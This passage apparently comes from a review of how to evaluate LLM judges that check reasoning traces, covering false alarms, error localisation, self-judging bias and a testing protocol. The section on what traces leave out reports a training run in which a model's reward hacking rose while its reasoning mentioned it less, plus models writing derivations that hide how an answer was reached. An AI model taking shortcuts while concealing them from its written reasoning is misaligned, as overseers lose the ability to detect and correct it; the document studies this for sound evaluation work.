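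| Qwen2.5 14B, checks every step | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checks every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 | 74.0% |

The last column shows why testing a judge only on flawed traces can mislead. Llama flagged every correct run, yet it located the faults about as often as the judge with no false alarms. These were short, scripted runs with inserted faults, and both models are small, so the results are little evidence of how current frontier judges perform. But for any judge, a test using only flawed traces would miss false alarms on correct runs.

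### The right step with the wrong explanation

Llama's result also shows that a judge can pick out the right step without correctly identifying what is wrong with it. Mohammadi had the judges identify which of the six types of fault had occurred. Llama's F1 averaged only 0.31 across the types, compared with 0.61 for the Qwen judge that checked every step.

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) reports similar evidence from medicine. It tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. A common failure was to call both notes erroneous. On one test set, the models had pointed to the faulty sentence in the erroneous note in an average of 70% of these failed pairs. In 38%, they had pointed to both the faulty sentence and its correct version in the other note. They seem to have recognised where an error was likely without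 being able to tell whether there was one.

A wrong explanation matters little if a program only deletes the flagged trace, but much more if a solver uses it to repair the step or a person relies on it to decide whether the judge is right. The usual benchmarks don't measure whether explanations are correct. Even for the detailed defect lists of Wang and colleagues, the scoring uses only the step numbers.

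Checking explanations automatically is also hard. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers based on retrieved documents, in which the researchers changed certain values. When the judges flagged an error, they cited one of the altered passages 94.0% to 98.5% of the time. But their description of the wrong claim contained the changed value only 71.0% to 83.6% of the time, mostly because they paraphrased it. A program that looked for the exact value would have rejected many good explanations.

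### Judging a model's own traces

A model might be a poor judge of its own reasoning, since whatever led it to make a mistake could also lead it to accept the mistake. In early 2025, He and colleagues found signs of this on the long traces of DeltaBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview also did worse on their own. But the two scores came from different traces, so a model could also have scored lower on its own because the errors in them were harder to find.

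Newer tests control for this, but their results conflict. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had given to questions about medical images. Even after a statistical model adjusted for differences in the judges' leniency and in how easy each model's errors were to accept, all six judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. *Eval-Pair Matrix*, by contrast, compared different judges' verdicts on the same answer and found almost no overall difference in recall between the model that had written the answer and the others.

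One possible explanation is the source of the errors. A model that misreads an image will probably misread it again when it checks its answer, but it has no particular reason to repeat an error that someone introduced by replacing a value in a document. Errors in reasoning traces are mostly the model's own, so a developer should be cautious about using the solver as its own judge.

The physics study found no clear effect either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged its own traces, and Fable 5 judged those of Claude Opus 4.7. The share of errors each judge caught in these traces differed from the share it caught in other traces by 7 to 12 percentage points, but the direction of the difference reversed for both judges when they received the correct answer. The study had too few traces to detect a difference smaller than about 20 points.

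Using a different model may still help because it finds different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6, in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 each reviewed the material, and their F1 scores did not differ significantly. However, both models found only 41.2% of the errors that at least one of them found.

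One review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also could not fully verify the records of Claude's reviews. The results support trying a second model, but they don't show that this is always better than repeating the best one.

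### What the written trace leaves out

A judge can check only the text of a trace, which may not show the computation that produced the answer. Suppose the notebook trace puts the discount at 14 euros, calculates a bill of 39 euros and then gives the change as 9 euros. The answer is correct but doesn't follow from the written steps, so the model must have obtained it in some way that the trace leaves out. A judge would be right to flag the discount, but that would not explain how the model reached its answer.

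*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into models' written reasoning. The models often reached the correct answer anyway, sometimes even though the written reasoning remained wrong. The reverse case is harder for a judge to notice. A model could recall an answer from its training data and then write a sound derivation for it, leaving no error in the text for the judge to find.

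Training can make a trace less informative. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, to estimate the effect of training directly on the written reasoning (Gemini 4 Argon safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). Over the run, terms related to *reward hacking* (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent, while signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

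Reading traces more accurately cannot overcome this limit. For many uses the limit is harmless, since a wrong step in a proof is wrong however the model arrived at it. But people who use the trace to find out why a model acted as it did also need evidence from outside the reasoning, such as the finished code or the record of an agent's actions. In Google's training run, the signs of shortcuts were in the solutions, which a judge could inspect even when the reasoning no longer mentioned the shortcuts.

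### A test protocol for a judge

These failures suggest how to test a judge before relying on it:

1. **Collect suitable traces.** They should match the intended use in subject, length and the models that wrote them, and the errors should be the models' own. Include sound traces, and traces with a correct answer and a false step. If a judge raises no false alarms on $n$ sound traces, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$. For 100 traces this is 3.6%. If only one run in 20 were faulty, a rate that high would make almost half of the flags false for a judge like the better one in Mohammadi's test. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 370 sound traces without a false alarm.

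2. **Have people label the errors.** At least two people should label each trace independently under written rules, and the judge should receive the same rules. The rules need to cover abandoned attempts and errors that the solver later corrects. Agreement between the labellers indicates how high a judge's localisation score could reasonably be.

3. **Run the judge answer-blind.** The prompt should contain neither the correct answer nor a reference solution, and the trace should contain no other hint about where the error is. Theron, for instance, removed the solver's stated confidence before the judge read the steps. If the judge will have reference answers in use, run it a second time with them, after checking that they are correct.

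4. **Score detection and localisation separately.** Report the share of flawed traces flagged, the share of sound traces passed and the share of errors located exactly. Give the results for right and wrong final answers separately. It helps to include the scores of a judge that flags everything and, for runs with a reference, of a program that only compares answers. When several traces answer the same question, calculate the margins of error by resampling questions rather than traces, as Yeadon and colleagues did, because such traces are not independent.

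5. **Read some of the explanations.** A person should check a sample in which the judge named the right step, and count how often it also described the error correctly.

6. **Swap the answer.** Choose the traces and comparisons before running the test. Give the judge each flawed trace with its own wrong answer presented as correct, and each sound trace with a wrong answer from another attempt at the same question. In the physics study this took at most 132 extra calls per judge. Compare the verdicts with those for the true answer and for no answer on the same traces. If they change substantially, the judge's scores with a reference answer partly measure agreement with that answer, and the answer-blind scores are the better guide to how well it checks reasoning.
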